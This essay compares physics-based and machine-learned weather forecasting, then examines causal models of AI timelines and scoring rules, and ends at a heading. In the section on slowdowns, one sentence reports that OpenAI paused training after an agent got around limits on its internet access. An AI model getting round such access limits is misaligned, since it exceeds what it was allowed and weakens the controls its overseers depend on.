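In the past few years, researchers have built AI systems that usually predict the weather better than forecasts based on the equations that govern the air, even though the systems are never given those equations. Weather prediction is the obvious example to cite for the view that a good forecast needs a causal model, because meteorologists know the equations, and airlines and emergency services rely on their forecasts every day.

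### How a physics-based forecast works

A physics-based forecast starts with an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. Satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations supply tens of millions of usable measurements a day. These leave gaps, so the forecasting centre adjusts its latest forecast to fit the new measurements. The result, called an *analysis*, gives the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point on a three-dimensional grid.

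A computer then uses the equations of motion and the laws for heat, mass and water to work out how each value will change over the next few minutes. The result becomes the new starting state, and the calculation repeats until it covers ten days or more. As a simplified example, suppose the wind blows at 10 metres per second from a direction in which the air gets 1°C colder every 100 km. In six hours the air travels 216 km, so the temperature drops by about 2.2°C.

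Small errors in the analysis grow, so a single run can be badly wrong. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore runs an *ensemble*, which repeats the forecast 50 times from slightly different starting states. If a storm hits a city in 15 of the 50 runs, the estimated probability is 30%.

The first attempt to use the method failed. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published a hand calculation of how the air pressure over part of Germany had changed during six hours in 1910. He got a rise of 145 hectopascals, about the difference between normal pressure and the pressure at the centre of the strongest typhoon on record, when the real pressure had hardly changed. Peter Lynch later repeated the calculation with smoothed starting data and got a realistic answer. Richardson's equations were essentially right, but small inconsistencies in his measurements had caused the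 error.

In 1950 a team led by Jule Charney made the first computer forecasts, using a much simpler equation. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute.

Faster computers could not extend the forecasts forever. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so each halving of the error in the analysis extends the useful range by less than the one before. If errors doubled every two days at every scale, each halving would add two days. If the gains instead shrank from two days to one day, half a day and so on, they could never total more than four days. Lorenz put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

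Forecasters have moved steadily towards that limit. In 2015 Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated that the useful range had been growing by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

### Equations, measurements and scores

Known equations are only one reason for this success. Forecasters also measure the whole atmosphere several times a day, and they soon find out whether they were right. ECMWF starts a new forecast every six hours, or about 1,460 times a year, and each one covers many places, heights and days. If a change to the model makes it worse, forecasters will see that in the scores within months.

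AI forecasting has nothing like the equations of motion. Researchers have found regular relations between computing power and some measures of performance, but no established law connects computing power to the ability to do a scientist's job. Forecasters have better measurements than theory, because they can track chips, spending and test results, though there is no agreed measure of the distance to AGI. They can also score predictions about next year's AI systems, but they have no resolved forecasts of AGI's arrival to learn from.

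This comparison doesn't show which of the three advantages weather forecasters need. Machine-learned weather models partly test this, because they use the measurements and the scores but not the equations.

### Forecasting without the equations

GraphCast, built by Google DeepMind, predicts the weather six hours ahead from the weather now and six hours ago. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained it by adjusting its 36.7 million parameters to reduce its errors on the weather of 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 six-hour steps. They compared it with ECMWF's best single forecast on the weather of 2018. GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable, a height and a number of days ahead. It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

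GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, produces an ensemble by building each forecast from random noise, so repeated runs give different possible futures. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets for 2019. Those forecasts started from a reconstruction of past weather, which a forecaster wouldn't have had at the time. But *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that a version started from ECMWF's operational data still beat ECMWF's ensemble on more than 96% of targets for 2023.

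ECMWF itself now runs a machine-learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based one. AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*), and a 51-member ensemble version followed that July (*Beyond Resolution*, 2025). At the launch, ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on many measures. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that a version covering ocean waves cuts errors in wave height by about 10% compared with ECMWF's physics-based wave forecasts.

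The newest results cover tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's FGN, a successor to GenCast, on 41 cyclones from 2025. FGN predicted the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of them, but the peak winds it predicted were too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) addressed that weakness by also training a model on the recorded tracks and strengths of nearly 5,000 cyclones. The model's average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 km, against 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted wind strength better than a specialised American physics-based model. The gain amounted to at least a day of extra warning, about as much as the previous decade of progress, and it came from better data and training, without added equations.

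A forecaster can predict the weather well without writing down its causes, but these AI models still rely heavily on the work of people who did. GraphCast and GenCast learned from ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF made by fitting a physics-based model to old observations. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, trained ECMWF's system on ERA5 and on its operational analyses, which also come from a physics-based model. Most AI forecasts also start from such an analysis, so physical equations have already filled the gaps between measurements. Some researchers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations.

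The networks may also have learned some of the causes. Hakim and Masanam disturbed the atmosphere in a small area, in a way unlike anything in the training data, and an AI model still predicted a realistic response. This is a little like an intervention on a causal model. But Moldovan and colleagues report that an early version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more rain from rising warm air than rain in total. They fixed this by building the limits into the network, which also improved its rain forecasts, so a little physical knowledge helped even a system that had learned mostly from data.

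### Training without the strongest storms

Average scores barely test how AI models handle weather beyond their training data, because such weather is rare. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created that situation on purpose. They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train, and trained five new copies from scratch on each of five selections of weather from 1979 to 2015. They then tested the copies on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

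| What the researchers removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong cyclones | About as good |
| All cyclones of Category 3 to 5, also a quarter of the data | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific only | Much better than with none, usually worse than with all |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Much better than with none, usually worse than with all |

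The random removal shows that the failure didn't come from having less data. The copies trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather as well as the others did, and they predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, but they failed to predict the storms' strength. If a forecast began while a storm was still weak, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day, then almost stopped strengthening when it reached the limit of the training data. If the storm was already strong when the forecast began, the copies predicted that it would weaken.

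In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Every forecast from these copies showed the storm weakening at first. Nothing in the forecasts indicated an error, so someone relying on them would have prepared for a Category 3 storm.

The training data included storms outside the tropics with equally low air pressures. These didn't help the network predict strong tropical cyclones, probably because they draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water. Training on strong cyclones in another ocean did help. The network could generalize from one strong cyclone to another, but not from weak cyclones to strong ones.

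The experiment covered one fairly old model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect similar results for other models because those models learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) still calls it an open question whether models that learn from data can produce events more extreme than any in their training data.

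GraphCast and AIFS predicted an April 2024 storm over Dubai that was heavier than any in their training data for that region, probably because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area, while the most in the training data for the region was 33 mm. Both models predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that the training data contained similar storms in other regions with as much rain or more. The researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms, although they didn't repeat the full experiment of retraining each model from scratch.

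### The dispute over record heat

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied temperatures and winds that broke the 1979–2017 record for their place and month. Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models they tested had smaller errors than ECMWF's single physics-based forecast, but the physics-based forecast did better on record-breaking weather. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions were capped near the old maximum.

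In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison was unfair, because the AI models in it aim to predict the average of the possible outcomes, while a physics-based run shows one possible outcome. If the record is 41°C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C, the average is 40°C. A model that predicts the average will never forecast a record in this case, while a single run might do so half the time. But if the single run is a random draw from these two outcomes, the average still has the smaller mean squared error, even on days that reach 42°C (4 against 8). The objection therefore explains the AI models' larger errors less well than it explains why they predicted too few records.

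Wessel and colleagues also compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for heat in 2022, and the AI ensembles performed better. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, Google's operational version of FGN. A standard statistical correction for the physics-based model's usual errors reduced its share to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models were still more accurate overall.

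These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment. A record temperature for one place and month can be ordinary somewhere else, so an AI model's training data may include plenty of similar days. The models trained without strong cyclones had no similar examples from any region.

### An event with no precedent anywhere

AGI would also have no precedent anywhere, so nobody can improve a forecast of its arrival by studying how it arrived in another country. Forecasting from patterns in AI's record so far is similar to using the copies of FourCastNet that were trained without strong cyclones. The method may predict next year's AI systems very well, but a forecaster can't tell from that success whether it will still work close to AGI.

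The experiment doesn't show in which direction a forecaster who extends an exponential would be wrong. FourCastNet's forecasts were too weak because they drifted back towards the storms in its training data. The forecaster deliberately goes beyond her data, so she could easily overshoot.

Physics-based models can forecast a storm unlike any on record because the same laws govern weak and strong storms, and physicists have tested those laws in many other settings. A causal model of AI progress doesn't necessarily have this advantage. If its estimates of the effect of computing power or research effort come from the past fifteen years of AI, they may stop holding when AI systems start to do most of the research.

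### Climate projections

Climate projection is closer to AGI forecasting than weather prediction is, because it looks decades ahead and forecasters get few chances to check their results. It also answers the policy question of how much the world will warm if emissions follow a given path. Lorenz's limit prevents anyone from predicting whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2060, but it doesn't rule out projecting the average temperature, which depends on how much energy the Earth absorbs and loses.

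A simple version of the calculation is

eventual warming = S × log₂(C/280)

Here C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, 280 is its pre-industrial level, and S is the warming from each doubling. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates S at about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. The world would eventually warm by about 3°C if emissions raised the concentration to 560, and by about 2.1°C if governments held it at 450. The calculation leaves out other gases, but it shows how we can use a model to estimate the effect of a policy that nobody has tried.

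In 2007 the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong argued that the IPCC's projections of global warming were not scientific forecasts. They compared a chapter of the IPCC's latest report with 140 principles from research on forecasting, such as testing a method against simple alternatives. They found enough information to judge 89 of them and concluded that the IPCC had violated 72 of those. In their view, the projections were the opinions of scientists "transformed by mathematics", and a claim that the Earth would warm was no more credible than a claim that it would cool.

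The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth had written earlier that year that the IPCC doesn't make predictions, only projections of what would happen under given emissions. Green and Armstrong answered that the chapter itself often uses the terms "forecast" and "prediction". Climate scientists replied on the blog RealClimate that earlier projections had been more accurate than a forecast of no change. An audit of procedures also gives little weight to knowledge of the physics, which is the main reason to trust a climate model further into the future than a trend line.

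Other forecasting researchers took a middle position. In 2011 Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes found that simple statistical methods did well against a leading British climate model over periods of up to ten years, and they recommended combining the two. The longer record favours the climate scientists. The ten years from 2015 to 2024 were the ten warmest ever measured. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that ten matched the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 when they corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other influences on the climate. Some of the models had therefore been right about how the climate responds, even though they relied on wrong assumptions about what people would do.

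Green and Armstrong's complaint would be harder to answer if someone made it about AGI forecasts. A critic of the *AI 2027* timelines model made a similar one, comparing it to a climate model in which carbon suddenly becomes far more harmful because of a guess about Jupiter. One of the model's authors agreed that climate is fundamentally easier to model with numbers grounded in evidence, but argued that some inputs to an AGI forecast have to come from intuition and that publishing a model makes those intuitions easier to inspect. The critic didn't object to publishing the model, but wanted the assumptions that largely determined the date stated up front, along with tests of how changing them affected the date. Another participant doubted that intuition could supply very precise inputs, because nobody has had the feedback on AGI forecasts that would train it.

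## How good are the causal models of AI progress?

We can judge a causal model of AI progress by asking which of its inputs have been measured, which have been guessed, and how far the forecast date moves when the guesses change. In all the main models since 2020, more chips and better algorithms raise effective compute until AI reaches some milestone. The models differ in how they set the amount of effective compute the milestone takes, and in whether AI itself speeds up the research.

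### Models that start from the brain

Cotra's Biological Anchors model sets its target by comparison with the human brain. It has the simplest mechanism, because AI in the model has no effect on its own progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduces a later model, gives Cotra's median as 2050, a little earlier than the date in some other summaries.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 to using the brain to estimate how much computation AI will need. He argued that the amount depends on the algorithm, and that we can learn little from the brain about the needs of an algorithm that engineers haven't invented yet. Hans Moravec had made the same kind of estimate in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

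Cotra's largest error was to underestimate how fast algorithms improve. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, or improve by about 1.3 times a year. The only study available to her was OpenAI's work on image recognition, which Davidson also used. It implies about 1.7 times a year, and she rounded down. A METR model from 2026 uses 5 times a year. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but over five years they compound to gains of about 4, 15 and 3,000 times.

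Scott Alexander reassessed the model in 2026 and thinks the other inputs were more or less right, but that even the OpenAI figure would have given a date that was much too late. One reader suspected that Cotra had been drawn towards a socially acceptable date, and would have adjusted something else if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied that he believed this less after looking into it, because she had only one study to choose from. The reader answered that Cotra made about five changes when she moved to an earlier date in 2022, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she had other ways to reach an earlier date. Nobody can settle this now, but any model with many adjustable inputs is open to the same suspicion.

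In 2023 Tom Davidson kept Cotra's way of setting the target and added a feedback loop. His model divides research on chips and software into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. That speeds up research, which raises effective compute again. A central input is his guess at how much more effective compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them. With Davidson's inputs, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model with updated inputs gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about ten years earlier.

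GATE, a model by Epoch AI, also models the rest of the economy. In it, output grows as AI does more of the world's work, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. With its median inputs, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. It is better suited than the others to questions about investment, but it takes its estimate of the compute needed for AGI from the same comparison with the brain.

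Yudkowsky was right that algorithms would be the weak point. But the comparison with the brain may have been more useful than he thought, since later models built on it give dates close to those from newer methods. We can't yet tell whether those dates are right.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, used METR's time horizon instead of the brain. It forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of its two versions, the forecasters decided what time horizon such a system would need and extended METR's trend to that point. They then moved the date earlier to allow for AI speeding up research. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, says the dates in the *AI 2027*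 story were similar to the median that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, held when they started writing, so the story was not simply based on the model's output.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Its main target was a curve to which the forecasters had given a weight of about 45%. On this curve, the horizon starts at 15 minutes (at an 80% success rate) and first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take

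4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the beginning of 2029. After t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. Since the 45 doesn't depend on H₀, the curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it begins. Suppose that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, as Lifland assumed. From 15 minutes, the curve gets there in 37 months. From 15 nanoseconds, a starting point 60 billion times lower, it gets there in 45. A Reddit user ran the whole simulation from 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The median did move to 2035, presumably because many of the simulations used a plain exponential.

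The forecasters had also entered the 15 minutes and the 10% as exact figures. titotal drew two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, that both fit METR's data closely. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. When titotal ran the forecasters' model backwards, it matched neither METR's earlier measurements nor any plausible history of how much AI had sped up research.

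The forecasters conceded much of the criticism and blamed the poor fit to the past largely on a bug. Fixing it made the accelerating curve fit much better and the plain exponential fit worse, but they admitted this was luck, because they hadn't tested the model on past data before publishing it. Lifland agreed to drop one argument for acceleration after titotal showed that it counted against acceleration. The forecasters paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. With all the critics' corrections and a few of the forecasters' own, the median on Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

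They kept the accelerating curve, and now think they should have given it more than 45%. A system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If finite compute is enough to build one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. They also argue that long tasks all depend on much the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. titotal doubts this for language models, which can learn from far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

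The argument about infinite horizons is sound, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. The 10% from the first doubling was a guess. One of the forecasters said he would rather have given the curve some chance of starting to accelerate after each doubling, but didn't have time to add that.

### The model that replaced it

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, which predicts when the automated coder will arrive. The test is whether an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The model works as a loop:

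- Chips and software efficiency together give effective compute, which determines how much of the coding AI can do.
- Automated coding lets researchers carry out experiments faster, although they still need chips to run them.
- AI also improves at *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, so each experiment is worth more.
- More and better experiments raise software efficiency, and the loop starts again.

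In symbols, with S for software efficiency,

dS/dt = T × X × S^(1−β)

Here T is research taste, X is the rate at which the company completes experiments, and β controls how much harder further progress becomes as software improves.

With Lifland's median inputs, the old model's accelerating version gave a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

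| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need chips as well as labour | 1 year |

The project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. For example, the old model's developers hadn't noticed that it assumed software progress doesn't get harder. The forecast moved five years in eight months because the old model lacked some mechanisms, and the new one may well lack others. With Lifland's inputs, the new model put the automated coder in late 2030, but he moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for possible mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't trust the model much, but trusted no other single method more.

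### How strong is the feedback?

Thomas Kwa of METR found the new model's 33 parameters hard to follow and built a version with eight, in about 15 hours of work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives this equation for it:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As f grows, people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, so L is divided by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute speed up research. The share f rises along an S-curve as effective compute, C × S, grows.

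If AI automates half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, research becomes 2^0.2 times as fast, a gain of only 15%. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much labour, and research is 2.5 times as fast. If β is 0.65, each tenfold gain in software efficiency is about 4.5 times as hard as the one before. In this model, automation alone can't sustain the present pace of progress, and the number of chips has to grow too.

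Most of the inputs are what Kwa calls educated guesses:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 2.6 times a year until 2029, then slower | Agrees with Epoch AI's near-term estimates |
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5 times a year | Estimates that Kwa calls highly uncertain |
| Share of research tasks automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% | Guess |
| Rise in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5 to 67 times | Guess |
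| Labour's share of the returns to research | 12% to 35% | Guess |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | Guess |

The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032. We can check this date by leaving out the feedback and assuming that effective compute keeps growing at its current rate of 13 times a year, from software and compute together. The middle values in the table would then give 99% automation in late 2031. The feedback therefore almost makes up for the rising difficulty of research and the slower growth in compute after 2029, but it doesn't produce an explosion. The same calculation gives dates from early 2029 to mid-2034 across the range of 4.5 to 67 times, and nobody has measured the actual number.

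Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his model, a later date requires both slow automation and sharply rising difficulty. This is useful to know about his model, but his claim about "any reasonable model" relies on ranges he describes as guesses.

The feedback would be self-sustaining if research kept accelerating with no new chips. The equation shows what that takes. If AI does all the research, and better software supplies proportionally more AI labour, then labour grows in step with S, and with compute fixed

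growth rate of S ∝ S^(α − β)

Growth speeds up only if α is greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35 and β is at least 0.3, so this almost never happens. The AI Futures Project is less sure, because it also counts improvements in research taste. In 38% of simulations that use Lifland's inputs and count only improvements in taste, each doubling of AI's contribution to research after full automation takes less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

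In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden study the same loop with compute for experiments held constant. They estimate that fully automated research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They base this on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific things automated researchers could do, and a simple formula for research output. In Kwa's equation, with α at 0.2, an eightfold speed-up from labour alone would require about 33,000 times as much labour. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is therefore about how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, which nobody has tested near this scale.

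### One assumption and several dates

Kwa's main complaint about the 33-parameter model concerns the parameter that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to METR, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A reader who used the project's website to make each doubling as hard as the last (a plain exponential) got 2042.

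The project's own account gives a smaller effect. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a plain exponential delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon also keeps doubling about every four months, the date is 2030. The dates differ because Kokotajlo, Lifland and the website's visitors can each choose different values for the other inputs, including the horizon that an automated coder needs. The 2042 figure is therefore one of several dates that the model can give for exponential growth.

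In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in April that he had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's new tasks and added three AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6. These data led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

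A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. It starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026 and assumes a 2,000-hour working year. It leaves out research feedback and changes in compute growth, so its results are not the model's own.

| Horizon needed | First doubling | Plain exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | October 2031 | June 2029 |
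| 3 years | 4 months | March 2030 | July 2028 |
| 1 year | 4 months | September 2029 | May 2028 |

In the last column, the faster doubling brings the date forward by eleven months and the lower requirement by two. So most of the revision probably came from the doubling time, the input that METR's data bear on most directly. But the choice between the last two columns shifts the date by 16 to 28 months, and Moss's comparison of curves suggests that we can't make that choice from the data.

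### Measuring the speed-up instead

In its next update, for the second quarter, the AI Futures Project tried to rely less on the time horizon. The project admits that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It now prefers *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

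Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings, so the automated coder is 21 months away. Present uplift is very uncertain, but this matters less than we might expect:

| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Wait for the automated coder |
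|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bottom of the range in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low | 44 months |
| 1.7 | A private estimate, for all AI research labour | 24 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | An internal survey at Anthropic | 13 months |

The waits are calculated here from Kokotajlo's other two inputs, and all are proportional to the doubling time, the weaker of the two. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 with one model and at 4 with another that the company began using internally a few months later. Taken at face value, this means a doubling time of about two months. The project lengthens it to 3.5 months because the later model was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthens it again in deference to colleagues. Some of the apparent growth may also come from a change of method, because one figure is the median among especially heavy users of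 Anthropic's coding tool and the other is a geometric mean.

One reader of the update made the more basic objection that an AI system could make engineers many times faster and still be useless without them, so a company using it wouldn't lay them off. An uplift of 20 is evidence that AI is doing most of the coding, but it doesn't show that AI can do the rest alone.

A third version of the forecast extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three versions gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo stressed that he had guessed the inputs without first working out the results. Still, the same few people chose the inputs for all three versions, which share the rest of the model, including its forecast of compute. The project's members say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The project's overall forecasts moved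 only slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, who contributed his own inputs for the first time, thought the model too confident and lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

### What would a slowdown do?

We can manipulate these models on a computer. For example, we can freeze compute in Kwa's equation in January 2026 and see what happens over two years. We calculated the figures below using values near the middle of his ranges, since Kwa didn't publish such a run.

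| After two years | Compute keeps growing | Compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6.8 times | Unchanged |
| Software efficiency | 19 times | 7 times |
| Current growth in software efficiency | 4.2 times a year | 1.9 times a year |
| Share of research automated | 77% | 54% |

In Kwa's model, algorithmic progress slows sharply during a freeze, whereas in the toy model it continued at the same rate. A freeze would therefore be much more effective if Kwa's model is right. But this result depends on the exponents α, ζ and β, which Kwa guessed. It also assumes that researchers carry on as before, although Lifland expects that automated researchers could shift to work that needs fewer experiments.

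The AI Futures Project's model now simulates the training of the leading AI system. One purpose of this addition is to predict the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. It also corrects the model's earlier assumption that a company could benefit from better algorithms without taking the time to train a new system.

The same update specifies that the forecasts now give the date on which a milestone would arrive if progress went "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government stepping in to slow it down. Previously, the project's supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming none. With the new condition, forecasters don't have to guess what governments will do, but their forecasts are also harder to prove wrong. If 2028 passes without an automated coder after a series of pauses,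 the forecasters can say that the condition wasn't met. To test the model then, we would need to know how much delay it had predicted from those pauses.

The AI Futures Project's update doesn't test the model's predictions against the effect of any real pause, although OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. The August pause would have been too short to reveal much. If the horizon doubles every four months, a two-week delay leaves it about 8% lower than it would have been, while METR's typical error is a factor of two in each direction.

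OpenAI's pauses also fail Woodward's third condition, because the company stopped training when its systems had become capable enough to cause trouble. Other companies continued, and OpenAI's own researchers may have kept having ideas while the chips were idle.

Kwa would like to test his model on data from before 2026, but he thinks this probably isn't feasible, because AI did so little of the research before 2025 that the feedback would hardly show. METR's horizon estimates also have an error of roughly a factor of two. With a four-month doubling time, a company would have to stop all progress for about four months to fall that far behind.

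## How can a timeline forecast be judged before the event?

Kwa can't yet test his model on past data, and waiting for AGI won't test it very well either, because AGI can first arrive only once. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and another gives it 18% (Davidson's central and high estimates). If it doesn't arrive, an outcome to which the first gave 92% and the second 82%, the odds in favour of the first forecaster rise by a factor of 0.92/0.82, or 1.12. Someone who had trusted them equally would now favour the first by 53% to 47%. If AGI does arrive, the odds move towards the second by a factor of 0.18/0.08, or 2.25, and the same person would favour the second by 69% to 31%.

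Checking every year doesn't help, because the yearly factors multiply to the same 1.12. More questions would help, but the arrival of AGI is only one question. If 8% were exactly right, it would take about 73 unrelated questions like this one, on average, before the odds in favour of the first forecaster reached 20 to 1.

### A milestone that people can check

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found many of them too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it's unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is clear enough to judge. Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to judge, though. Another from 1980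 said that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, and the researchers who checked it had to guess, partly because their sources had no figures for that exact year.

Most of the old forecasts also came without probabilities. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time has done well if she gave each one a 50% chance and poorly if she gave each 90%.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recommends forecasting targets that are well defined, objectively checkable, likely to happen soon and informative about progress that matters to decision makers. Finding a target that meets all of these conditions is hard. For example, the test for an automated coder depends on whether a company would rather give up its software engineers or its coding AI, which is informative but which outsiders can't check.

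### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The most common is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Probability of AGI by 2036 | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| 18% | 0.672 | 0.032 |
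| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects the best (lowest) score when she states what she really believes. If she believes that AGI by 2036 has an 18% chance, her expected score is 0.148 if she says 18%, 0.158 if she says 8%, and 0.18 if she says 0%. If the errors were not squared, she would expect 0.295 for saying 18% and only 0.18 for saying 0%, so she would do best to say that AGI by 2036 was impossible.

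Another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If AGI arrives after one forecaster gave it 0.1% and another gave it 8%, their Brier scores are fairly similar, at 0.998 and 0.846, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 2.5.

### Calibration and skill

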